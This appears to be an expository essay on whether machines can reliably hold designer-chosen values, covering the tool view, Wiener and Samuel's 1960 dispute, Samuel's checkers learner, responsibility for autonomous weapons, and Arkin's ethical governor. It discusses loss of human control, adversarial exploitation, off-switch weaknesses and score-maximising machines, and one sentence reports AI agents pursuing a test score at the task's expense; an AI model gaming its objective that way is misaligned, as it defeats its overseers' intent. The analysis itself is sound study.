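# Whether machines can be given reliable values, and the view of robots as tools

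## The tool view, and what giving a machine values means

On the tool view, a machine has no purposes of its own and carries out those of the people who design and use it. The philosopher David Gunkel calls this the "standard instrumental theory of technology", and most people apply it without a thought to hammers, cars and dishwashers. Applied to robots, it has the attractive implication that people should be able to give them good purposes, since all their purposes come from people. On this view, a military robot will spare civilians because its designers decided that it would.

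Critics object that such values are hard to write down, hard to check, and hard to maintain once the machine is in use. Much of the debate concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Each such weapon has a designer who builds it, a deployer (usually an army) that fields it, and an operator who runs it. They do not always want the same thing, and grouping them as "the people who design and use it" understates how much that matters.

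### What machines are, and how people should build them

The tool view, in its descriptive form, is a claim about what machines are. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers-playing program, stated it in *Science* in 1960. The philosopher Deborah Johnson defended a version of it in *Computer systems* (2006), starting from the account of action that most moral theories share. On that account, an agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act", which cause an outward action, and that action affects someone whom it can help or harm.

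Johnson grants that a computer meets every condition except the one about mental states. A computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But in her view the computer lacks, above all, the intention to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her, but only John picks up a gun and fires. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freedom to form the intention, which she says machines lack.

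Some learning systems behave in ways their programmers cannot predict, which looks a little like freedom. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether a machine's unpredictability resembles a person's in the way that matters morally. This answer is weak on its own, because the same ignorance would stop anyone from concluding that the two differ. But she also has an argument about where a machine's behaviour comes from.

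Johnson argues that designers leave an artefact "poised to behave" in certain ways, and users supply the input that triggers that behaviour. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, nobody intended that death, but the intentions of designers and soldiers explain why the mine lay there and why it exploded. Johnson also considers a harder case, in which a program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns as it goes, until neither designer nor user knows precisely how it works. She thinks the same account applies, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, people who build or launch something they do not understand are taking a risk, and they should be careful about what they put into the world.

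The descriptive form of the tool view offers little to anyone who hopes to give a robot good values. A landmine can work exactly as designed and still kill someone nobody wanted dead. So the descriptive form can be true of a machine that acts against the wishes of everyone who made it. The fact that we made a machine does not by itself show that it will do what we want. Johnson calls computers moral entities rather than neutral instruments, because their design affects what people do with them.

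*Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, defends the normative form of the tool view, a claim about how people should build, own and describe robots. Bryson uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and she thinks that nobody should build a robot that is a person. In an update to her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she gives an economic reason: people will own whatever they manufacture, nobody should own a being with moral claims, and so manufacturers should leave out the traits that create such claims. She advises builders to back up a robot's memory off site, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

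Bryson's advice rests on a factual claim that people determine a robot's goals, either directly, by specifying its intelligence, or, more indirectly still, by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. If a robot's only goals come from its owner, one can reasonably call it an extension of the owner. The number of steps between person and goal may not matter for assigning responsibility, but it matters a great deal for control, since a designer who specifies only how a machine learns is much less able to determine what it ends up doing. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that the place of AI in society calls for normative rather than descriptive reasoning. Even where the factual claim is doubtful, her advice can still hold as a demand that designers build only machines whose goals they do determine.

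### Three ways to give a machine a value

In a modest sense, a machine's values are the goals, prohibitions or learned tendencies that designers put into it to steer its choices. A machine can have such values without having a conscience. The philosopher Steve Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), points out that even someone who thinks robots are merely mechanisms has reason to want them to have "paraethics", a working substitute for ethics, because robots will make decisions that we would judge morally if a person made them.

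Designers can give a machine a goal to maximise. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every parcel it moves. Its software searches for the movements that earn the most points, so the designer does not have to foresee them. This makes the method appealing but also dangerous, because the software gives no weight to anything the score leaves out, such as whether the robot runs over a worker's foot.

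Designers can also write a rule that forbids or requires something. A robot lawnmower stops its blades whenever someone lifts it off the ground, even if there is grass left to cut. Ronald Arkin's design for a weapon controller uses rules of this kind to encode the laws of war. These are the international rules on the use of force, including the duties to tell combatants from civilians and to limit harm to civilians. A rule is easier to read than a score, but it can be hard for a robot to tell whether the rule's terms apply. A switch can detect that someone has lifted a lawnmower, but not whether a man on a roof is a civilian.

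Training produces a value that nobody writes down. An email filter trained on thousands of messages that people have marked as junk tends to divert similar messages. Its designers chose the examples and the learning method but not the tendency itself, and they cannot read it by inspecting the filter. This is Bryson's most indirect case, and Johnson's learning worm is an example of it.

### Specification, verification and retention

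Whichever approach designers choose, a reliable value has to meet three requirements. *Specification* means stating the value precisely enough for a machine to act on it as intended. *Verification* means showing, by proof or by testing, that the machine acts on the value as stated. *Retention* means keeping the value in force after deployment, when other people try to change, deceive or exploit the machine. The lawnmower's rule meets all three easily because it depends on one switch, an engineer can test that switch in an afternoon, and hardly anyone gains by defeating it.

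War makes each test harder because the machine has to work in conditions chosen by an adversary, a person or force that studies it and acts to make it fail.

One difficulty is specifying what the machine should do. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order does not know what the robot will count as hostile. An enemy has every reason to make hostile forces harder to identify, for instance by fighting out of uniform, and can also exploit a rule that works well.

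In *Fast forward to the robot dilemma* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007), US Army Major David Bigelow imagines a case of this. An Australian patrol with robots in "defend only" mode walks into an ambush in a Mogadishu market in 2025. A civilian working with the attackers crouches below one robot's gun, moves sideways whenever the robot moves, and throws himself into the line of fire just as it shoots at a positively identified attacker. The attackers withdraw at once, and video of the killing spreads online. UN investigators find that the programming was appropriate and fitted the rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when troops may use force.

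Bigelow tells the story to show that robots remain tools and that the people directing them remain responsible. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence of how real robots fail. But it describes a robot that followed its rule and failed because the attackers had planned around that rule, and deciding who is responsible would not fix that failure.

Verification is harder because testers can only sample conditions, and an enemy will look for conditions outside the sample. Danks gives the well-known example of putting pieces of tape on a stop sign, which makes many self-driving cars' vision systems classify it as a speed-limit sign without any change to their software. He expects every complex weapon to have similar weaknesses, and thinks designers can at most make them too difficult to exploit. In his view, AI researchers have been good at building systems that are reliable in particular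 settings, but much less good at building ones that recognise when the setting has changed.

It is hard to make a machine retain its values, partly because the means of correcting it are also a weakness. An operator would like an off switch, but Danks says an adversary "is going to try very hard to push the button themselves". He prefers that a human decide before the mission starts whether to go, and accepts that nobody may be able to recall the weapon afterwards. A machine's owner may also want to change its values, as when an army wants to remove a prohibition that the designer put in. The tool view by itself gives no reason to object, because the army is only adapting its tool.

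### Where the tool view begins to strain

Moshkina and Arkin surveyed opinion on this subject in 2007 for *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They asked people about a human soldier, a robot that serves as an extension of a soldier and is under the soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that controls its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. The 430 people who gave usable answers to the online questionnaire were volunteers, 89% were men, and more than half had experience in robotics research, so the figures are weak evidence of what any wider public thinks. The comparison between the robots is more useful, since the same people judged both.

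| Share who agreed or strongly agreed with using… | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six military roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average over four situations that involve taking life | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Reconnaissance only | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control only | 78% | 54% | 30% |

The averages fall 12 points when a robot under a soldier's control replaces the soldier, and another 22 or 23 when the soldier's control is removed. The gap nearly disappears in reconnaissance and is very wide in crowd control, where the machine would face civilians. So the respondents disliked machines acting alone where a machine would have to judge whom to harm, but not in general.

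Their answers on blame are harder to reconcile with the tool view. Moshkina and Arkin asked who would be responsible for a lethal mistake. When a soldier controlled the robot, 89% held the soldier significantly or very significantly responsible, and about 40% said the same of the robot's designer. When the robot was autonomous, the share rose to 71% for the designer and from 68% to 77% for higher military authorities. A defender of the tool view can explain these increases as responsibility passing to other people when there is no operator. But the share who blamed the robot itself also rose, from 18% to 41%, and a tool should get no blame in either case. The wording may explain some of this rise, because telling respondents that a robot controls its own decisions partly suggests that it is responsible. Another 41% said the autonomous robot was not responsible at all.

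Most respondents (59%) also agreed that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. Moshkina and Arkin took this to mean that ethical behaviour may matter more to people than human control. The refusal could also be read in a way that suits the tool view, as a safety catch that puts the designer's purpose ahead of the operator's. On either reading, calling the machine an extension of the people behind it does little to settle what it should do when designer and operator disagree.

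### Who answers for what the weapon does

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow bases his argument against autonomous weapons on blame. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing without that responsibility, he writes, treats the enemy "like vermin". He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction or targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge.

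Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the buyer of this risk. In any case, a machine that learns will make choices they neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer can answer for the weapons of 2007, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land wide. He thinks this comparison fails as autonomy grows, because a shell does not choose its target, and it is unfair to punish officers for choices that their orders did not determine.

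The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine, but holding it responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. That would remove the reason for sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow agrees that requiring a human to approve every shot avoids the problem for a time, but he doubts that armies will keep to this rule. Combat is getting too fast for human reactions, and the communications link between weapon and operator is an obvious target.

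Defenders of the tool view reply that the people who build and field the weapon remain responsible. Johnson argues that a machine's makers and users chose to run the risk of not knowing what it will do. Bryson's 2010 chapter compares blaming a robot with blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib for being "bad apples", which draws attention away from the chain of command that put them there. In a 2014 blog post, *Are robot weapons less responsible than child soldiers?*, she adds that as robots become easier to instruct, operators become more like commanders, and the only change is that commanders have fewer scapegoats. Military practice supports her view. Increment reports Danks as saying that in modern Western militaries, the person who deployed the weapon will answer for its failure.

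Bryson and Sparrow both compare robots with child soldiers, and both accept that a young child in combat is not responsible for what he or she does. Bryson concludes that the adults in command are responsible. Sparrow concludes that there may be no one responsible, because the adults do not control the child. Bryson's argument is stronger on this point. An officer who sends children into battle has done something terrible whether or not he could foresee each killing. The same is true of an officer who releases a weapon he cannot predict, because he is to blame for the decision to release it.

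But artillery officers can fairly answer for stray shells because they know roughly how far shells stray. An officer who used a learning weapon without comparable figures could answer only for the decision to use it. Someone who holds the tool view and takes responsibility seriously would then tell the officer not to use the weapon until someone has verified how it behaves, which in practice is close to Sparrow's conclusion.

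### Trusting what a machine will do, and trusting why

*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) addresses that officer's difficulty. It distinguishes two kinds of trust. One requires only judging that something is predictable and reliable, and suits any artefact. The other is the trust people place in one another, and rests on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. An earlier slide presentation by Roff and Danks, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describes this as the difference between knowing *what* the trusted party will do and knowing *why*. Soldiers need to know only what a rifle or a truck will do, but they need to know why a comrade will act, because training cannot cover every situation and they have to rely on the comrade's judgement in the rest.

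An autonomous weapon fits neither case well. If it adapts to changing conditions, nobody can predict its behavior well enough to trust it as equipment. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers are unlikely to know its reasons, and talk of reasons may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Roff and Danks describe such weapons as "not mere tools, but not moral agents" and draw the odd-sounding conclusion that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

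Not everyone accepts that soldiers need the deeper kind of trust. The British defence institute RUSI defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to the machine's intentions or morality. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members' trust in AI partners rests on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight, which is much closer to trust in equipment than to trust in a comrade. This finding describes the trust that service members have, but Roff and Danks are making a claim about what it should rest on when a weapon meets a situation that nobody tested, where technical specifications are of little help.

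They suggest three remedies, which may all be needed together. Each system could have a specialist handler, as military dogs do; the machine could train alongside its whole unit; and the development and purchasing process could ensure that everyone understands the weapon and its uses. A British defence training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, links their concerns to the Ministry of Defence's rules of November 2024. Those rules require qualified staff, assessment throughout a system's life, and explainability, which is the requirement closest to the "why".

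Assigning a handler is the most concrete of the proposals, but the comparison with dogs shows its limit. A dog's temperament is fairly stable, so what a handler learns from a year of working with one will still be true next month. A software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, and the handler would have to learn it again.

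## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, 1960: whether a machine only carries out its programmer's intentions

In May 1960, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also disagreed with the many people who took this to mean that a machine's makers could always interrupt it or change its course. Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, replied in the same journal in September with his statement of the tool view. Both men had in mind Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, which got better with practice.

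### How people lose control of a machine they built

Wiener grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he worries that they will understand it too late. Computers already worked far faster than people on some tasks, so a machine could finish a job long before anyone understood how it was doing it. He compares this to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop his car before it hits a wall.

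Learning makes the problem worse. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to features such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, adds them up for each possible move, and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the same trick every time. A learning program also goes back over past games, looks for the weights that best fit the wins as opposed to the losses, and plays with those. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours, checkers programs of this kind could beat the people who had programmed them, and that opponents found the programs original. He concludes that they escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers, though he does not claim that the makers have no control at all.

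The makers lose track of the steps between their instructions and the result. This makes an off switch less useful than it seems, since they may not know when to use it. Wiener compares them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot feel where their limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output can stop it whenever he likes, but he may still go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

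Wiener then says he expects machines to grant wishes the way the charm does in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. A friend who heard the wish would have known that the father did not want the money if it meant his son's death, but a machine has only what its users told it. If it also acts too fast for anyone to step in, its users had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The warning depends on that condition, because when people can watch the work and stop it, a badly stated purpose may only waste some of their time.

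Wiener also compares machines to slaves, and this is the weakest part of his case. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thinks that nobody can be completely both. He imagines clever Greek slaves who in practice ruled their duller Roman masters. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him. The comparison carries over only if machines have such wishes too, and Wiener gives no reason to think so. (Bryson's later advice to treat robots as servants assumes that builders can leave such wishes out.)

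### Winning a war on points

Wiener's military example combines speed, learning and literal-mindedness. He thought it quite possible that armies would use learning machines to control the launch of nuclear weapons. Simpler automata, he thought, probably already played some part. A learning machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave nobody alive, and the weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its own survival.

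As an invented example, suppose the officers who design a war game award 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and deduct 1 point for each of their own cities lost. One plan destroys 12 bases and loses 9 cities, so it scores 120 − 9 = 111. Another destroys 5 bases and loses no cities, so it scores 50. A machine that searches for the highest score will choose the first plan, even though its program has no fault. The officers all know that nine cities matter more than seven extra bases, but their scoring makes a city worth a tenth of a base.

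They could raise the deduction. At 8 points per city, the first plan scores 48 and the second one wins. But if the machine then finds a way to destroy 13 bases for the same nine cities, that plan scores 58 and wins instead. To rule out every trade of this kind, the deduction for one city has to exceed the points for all the enemy's bases together. The machine would then do nothing if ending the war meant losing one city. The country may or may not want that, but somebody has to decide in advance and in numbers. The score still leaves out famine, disease and fallout.

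If the machine only recommends plans, a general can read a bad one and reject it. Wiener was worried about a machine that acts before the general has read anything, and about generals who would not know how to correct the machine's scoring. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, he points out that armies have always played war games with out-of-date rules, but that they used to have officers who had fought in real wars and knew better. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. He adds that a machine set to win will do so even if it means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer includes survival in the definition of victory.

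Wiener thought fail-safe devices were of little use against a danger that nobody had recognised. Engineers can design a pump to empty instead of exploding when it breaks, but only because they already know that pumps can explode. Wiener also suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were exploring the use of learning machines for the launch decision, but his only reason was that he knew of nothing to contradict it. His general worry is better supported than this suspicion, since researchers have run language models through simulated crises and found AI agents pursuing a test's score at the expense of the task.

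### Samuel's reply

Samuel disagreed with Wiener, writing that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in (the passages are reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

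Samuel's argument depends mainly on the clause about subsidiary intentions. Without it, a single unexpected move by the checkers program would refute him, because nobody put that move in. The clause lets him say that he put in the aim of winning and a method for working out what helps to win, and that the move follows from those. Johnson later gave the same answer about her learning worm.

Samuel's choice between magic and mechanism is less convincing. We can explain why the owner of Wiener's bottle factory goes bankrupt without magic or a theory of the human will. Samuel's reply does count against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves and his fear, taken from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, that machines would come to dominate people.

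Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener. He thought the older paper level-headed, but he accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In one draft he wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and in another that people who shared them were attacking the computer for human failings.

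By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, chiefly, as Samuel says, in storing and processing information. That is a fair reply to general pessimism about automation. But we can learn little from it about a weapon that nobody can interrupt, because people could check an information system's output before acting on it.

### What Samuel put into the checkers program

The checkers program is a good test of the dispute because its author described it in such detail. In the *IBM Journal* of July 1959, Samuel explains that it looks several moves ahead, gives each resulting position a score, and chooses its move on the assumption that the opponent will always make the reply that lowers the score most. The score is a weighted sum:

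score = c × (piece advantage) + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the position that the program uses to compare the two sides, and each w is that feature's weight. One feature, which Samuel came across more or less by accident, measures how widely the pieces spread out from a diagonal of the board.

Samuel wrote a list of 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. He also fixed the rules of the game, the method of looking ahead, the piece-advantage term, and the relative value of kings and ordinary pieces (three to two). He left the other weights to the program, including whether each should count for or against a position. He deliberately gave it no standard openings.

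The program set its weights by comparing its earlier scores with later ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it scored a position at 4 and then, after looking ahead on its next turn, arrived at 9. The earlier score was too low, so the features that raised it should get more weight and those that lowered it should get less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature predicted such changes and set the weights from that record. When a feature had ranked last eight times, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

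For much of its practice, the program played against itself in two versions, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's weights changed after each of its moves, while Beta's stayed the same throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights for the next game. If Alpha lost three times, the program removed Alpha's most heavily weighted feature from the sum so that Alpha would not stay stuck.

The results were erratic at first. In a series of 28 games, the program discarded 29 features, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Samuel revised the procedure and ran another series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. After 13 or 14 games it was clear that many features had started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting strengths as weaknesses or weaknesses as strengths.

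Samuel gave his checkers program the goal, the list of features and the procedure for finding the weights. He could not give it the weights themselves, because he did not know them. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a draft epilogue to his work on the program, Samuel (1980) says that the program never had access to the weights that expert players used and had to infer its own. He calls the result more a triumph of "brute speed" than a sign of any merit in the procedure.

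Some of the strategy also came from the opponents. Samuel found that bad play often misled the program. When an opponent blundered, the position turned out better than the score had predicted, and the program credited features that had not caused the improvement. He dealt with this by making smaller corrections when results were better than predicted than when they were worse. Wiener similarly observed that a learning machine absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponents.

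Wrong lessons are a nuisance in a checkers program, but an enemy would have good reason to teach them to a weapon. An enemy might also only need to exploit the weaknesses the weapon already has. Samuel reported that players well below master level found the limits of a later version of his checkers program and led it into kinds of play where it did very badly.

Wiener accepts that in one sense the designer built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argues that Samuel cannot have foreseen all its habits, because he could then have beaten it easily, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. This doesn't quite follow, because Samuel could have known every weight and still lost. He could not do the same arithmetic in the half minute the computer took over a move. The features that started with the wrong sign are better evidence that the program arrived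 at a strategy he had not foreseen.

The program's victories were also modest. Samuel was no expert, and with a little more practice he could beat it again. In 1962 it won a famous game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, says that Nealey's tournament results never justified that description and that both sides made serious mistakes. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two world championship contenders. Samuel concedes in his second paper on the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that it still could not outplay masters. Wiener had expected it to approach master level fairly soon, but his main argument does not depend on that,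 because a machine can surprise its maker without being better than everyone else.

### Where a goal comes from, and whether it is the right one

Samuel's 1959 paper contains one of the best illustrations of Wiener's warning. Samuel did not allow his checkers program to alter the piece-advantage term. If somebody reverses that term's sign, the program will try to lose its pieces, and its "give-away" checkers will improve with practice. More learning cannot correct this, because the reversed term defines what counts as doing well.

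The other is in a footnote. The program adjusts its weights so that the score it gives a position now will match the score it arrives at later. It could get a perfect match by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but that score would be useless for playing checkers. Samuel prevented this by requiring the score to include the piece advantage, which he could do because he had noticed the problem.

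In both cases all the machine's intentions come from the programmer, as Samuel said in his reply, but the programmer still does not get what he wants. Samuel was also right that surprising behaviour is no evidence of a will. But he did not show that a machine whose goals come from its maker will do what the maker wants, and Wiener's examples give good reason to doubt it. Wiener's war-game machine does not need a will to sacrifice nine cities, because it has no way to reject the score.

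Late in life, Samuel came close to agreeing with Wiener. In one of his drafts, he quotes a line from Wiener's older paper, that the dangers of machines are "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and adds that this conclusion is still valid. A war game that values a city at a tenth of a base is one such danger. The two men also had similar views on blame. Wiener attacks people he calls gadget worshipers, who like machines partly because they can shift responsibility for a disastrous decision onto a machine.

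Wiener and Samuel differed mainly over how much to worry, which depends on how many chances people get to correct their mistakes. Samuel had many, because he could run game after game of checkers at no risk, print out the leading weights, and return the program by hand to an earlier state if it had gone wrong. He had also picked a game with definite rules and a definite winner, and he noted that many economically important problems have no such rules. Even in checkers, experts seemed to use some concepts that he could not define well enough to program.

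Wiener proposed a human critic for tasks where nobody can write down what a good result is. His example was translation, where an expert would correct the machine's attempts as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's. This gives the machine a standard that nobody has to spell out. But it works only where an expert can recognise a good result and mistakes do little enough harm to learn from, and neither is true of nuclear war.

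## The ethical governor: laws of war written as rules for a robot

Wiener worried about a war-game machine that would go wrong because its score left out most of what its country cared about. The laws of war seem to give designers a better starting point, since governments have already written them down and agreed to obey them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, spent three years turning these laws into software with money from the US Army Research Office. He aimed to give a robot an artificial "conscience", as he put it in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009).

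The ethical governor remains the fullest published attempt to give a weapon values its designers chose. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working program that reasons explicitly about ethics. The law professor Philip Alston finds the idea far more problematic than Arkin suggests, but says nobody else had made the case so systematically. Park quotes Alston in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book.

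### Why a robot might do better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that a robot could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly in battle. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, also measure robots against soldiers and add that this may, sadly, be a low standard.

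Arkin's best reason for thinking that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers is that a robot can wait before shooting, because a commander can sacrifice it. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is reaching for a gun may shoot first, because guessing wrong could get him killed. A robot also feels no anger when a comrade dies. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He hopes that robots will avoid this, see through walls with better sensors, and combine reports faster than any person. He also thinks that a robot working alongside soldiers might deter crimes because it could report them.

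Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

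These figures show that soldiers' conduct could improve a lot, but not that robots would do better, because Arkin has measurements for the soldiers and only expectations for the machines. Armed drones wouldn't kick people, but they could still bomb the wrong house, and the survey provides little information about how often soldiers make that mistake. Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists would remain if robots replaced soldiers, including unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, and pressure from above for a high body count. Robots would lack soldiers' anger, but they would also lack the reluctance to fire found in studies Arkin cites, in which most soldiers with a chance to shoot at the enemy never did.

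### How the governor decides

Arkin's main safeguard is the ethical governor, which he named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The robot's controller proposes an action, and the actuators (motors and weapon releases) carry it out. The governor sits between the two and checks any proposal to use lethal force. It can block an attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it does not propose attacks itself.

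Because the governor is a separate module, designers can add it to a controller built without ethics in mind. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that Arkin and a colleague later used the same basic architecture in health care, to monitor how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argue that robots that look after children and old people also need moral standards.

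The weapon version stores each rule as a record. The record gives the rule's source, describes it in plain words, marks it as active or inactive, and classes it as a prohibition or an obligation to use force. It also contains a logical formula that the software can check. The formula for protecting cultural property is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProximityOfCulturalLandmark

The prohibition applies when both statements are true. The first means that the robot has identified the target as an enemy with enough certainty, and the second that the target is close to cultural property, such as a church or a museum. The rule this formula encodes forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula forbids attacks on anything near it, so somebody has to decide what distance counts as near.

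The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term store and the rules of engagement for the current mission in a short-term one. Each time the controller proposes an attack, the software turns the latest sensor readings and mission data into a fresh list of true statements and checks every active rule against it. Write F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations. The governor then allows force only if this is true:

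NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR … OR Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR … OR Oₙ)

The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the attack. A robot with an empty list of obligations would therefore never fire. This default is sensible because leaving an obligation off the list can prevent an attack but not cause one.

Before the robot can use lethal force, people must also have authorised it and accepted responsibility for it, and the robot's certainty about its target must exceed a threshold they set for the mission. If a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot treats him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

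An attack that passes these checks goes on to a proportionality step. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries the positions from which that weapon could destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of "carnage", a figure based on casualties and damage to buildings. It then checks the estimate against the collateral damage allowed by the target's military necessity score, which runs from 1 to 5. A score of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows a low level, 3 and 4 allow a medium level, and 5 allows a high level. If the estimate is too high, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

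Arkin's team invented the numbers in this step for the demonstration. They gave a 500-pound bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and assumed it could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. They gave the chain gun a 2% chance of success and a civilian damage radius of one foot.

### Who can overrule it

Arkin gives people several ways to control the governor. They can change the rules of engagement for each mission, but changing the stored laws of war requires two-key permission, so no single person can do it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that operators could also intervene in a particular attack, with a negative override, "like a big red button", to stop the robot from shooting, and a positive override to make it shoot after it has refused. Before a positive override, a program called the responsibility advisor would explain the refusal, and two people would then have to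 approve the attack.

The two-key rule keeps the text of the law in the machine, but the positive override lets two people set that text aside for one attack. The robot can then do what the stored law forbids, even though the text hasn't changed.

### Two attacks in a simulator

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The drone could attack only inside two designated "kill zones".

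In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers inside a kill zone, attending a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which makes the formula above true, so the governor blocks the attack.

In the other, less clear-cut scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and one of the mission's obligations is to engage enemy convoys. The proportionality step therefore searches for a place to drop a bomb. It rejects a position that would damage the hospital, then finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor allows the attack because the convoy's necessity score of 2 permits low collateral damage.

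Arkin's team calls the necessity of attacking enemy units in this area "relatively low" when it sets up the mission and "moderate" when it explains why the taxi is acceptable. This small slip matters because people in the taxi may die if someone scores the convoy at 2 instead of 1, and the software cannot check whether 2 is right.

The demonstrations show that the program applies its rules in the right order and can search for a less harmful way to attack. But the simulation supplied the facts, so the tests did not involve using camera images to distinguish a mourner from a soldier, or an empty taxi from a full one. The enemy did not react to the drone. No human pilots faced the same scenes, so the tests cannot support the claim that robots would behave better than people. Arkin describes the work as very preliminary and says it is too early to tell whether it will succeed.

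### How often a good classifier is wrong

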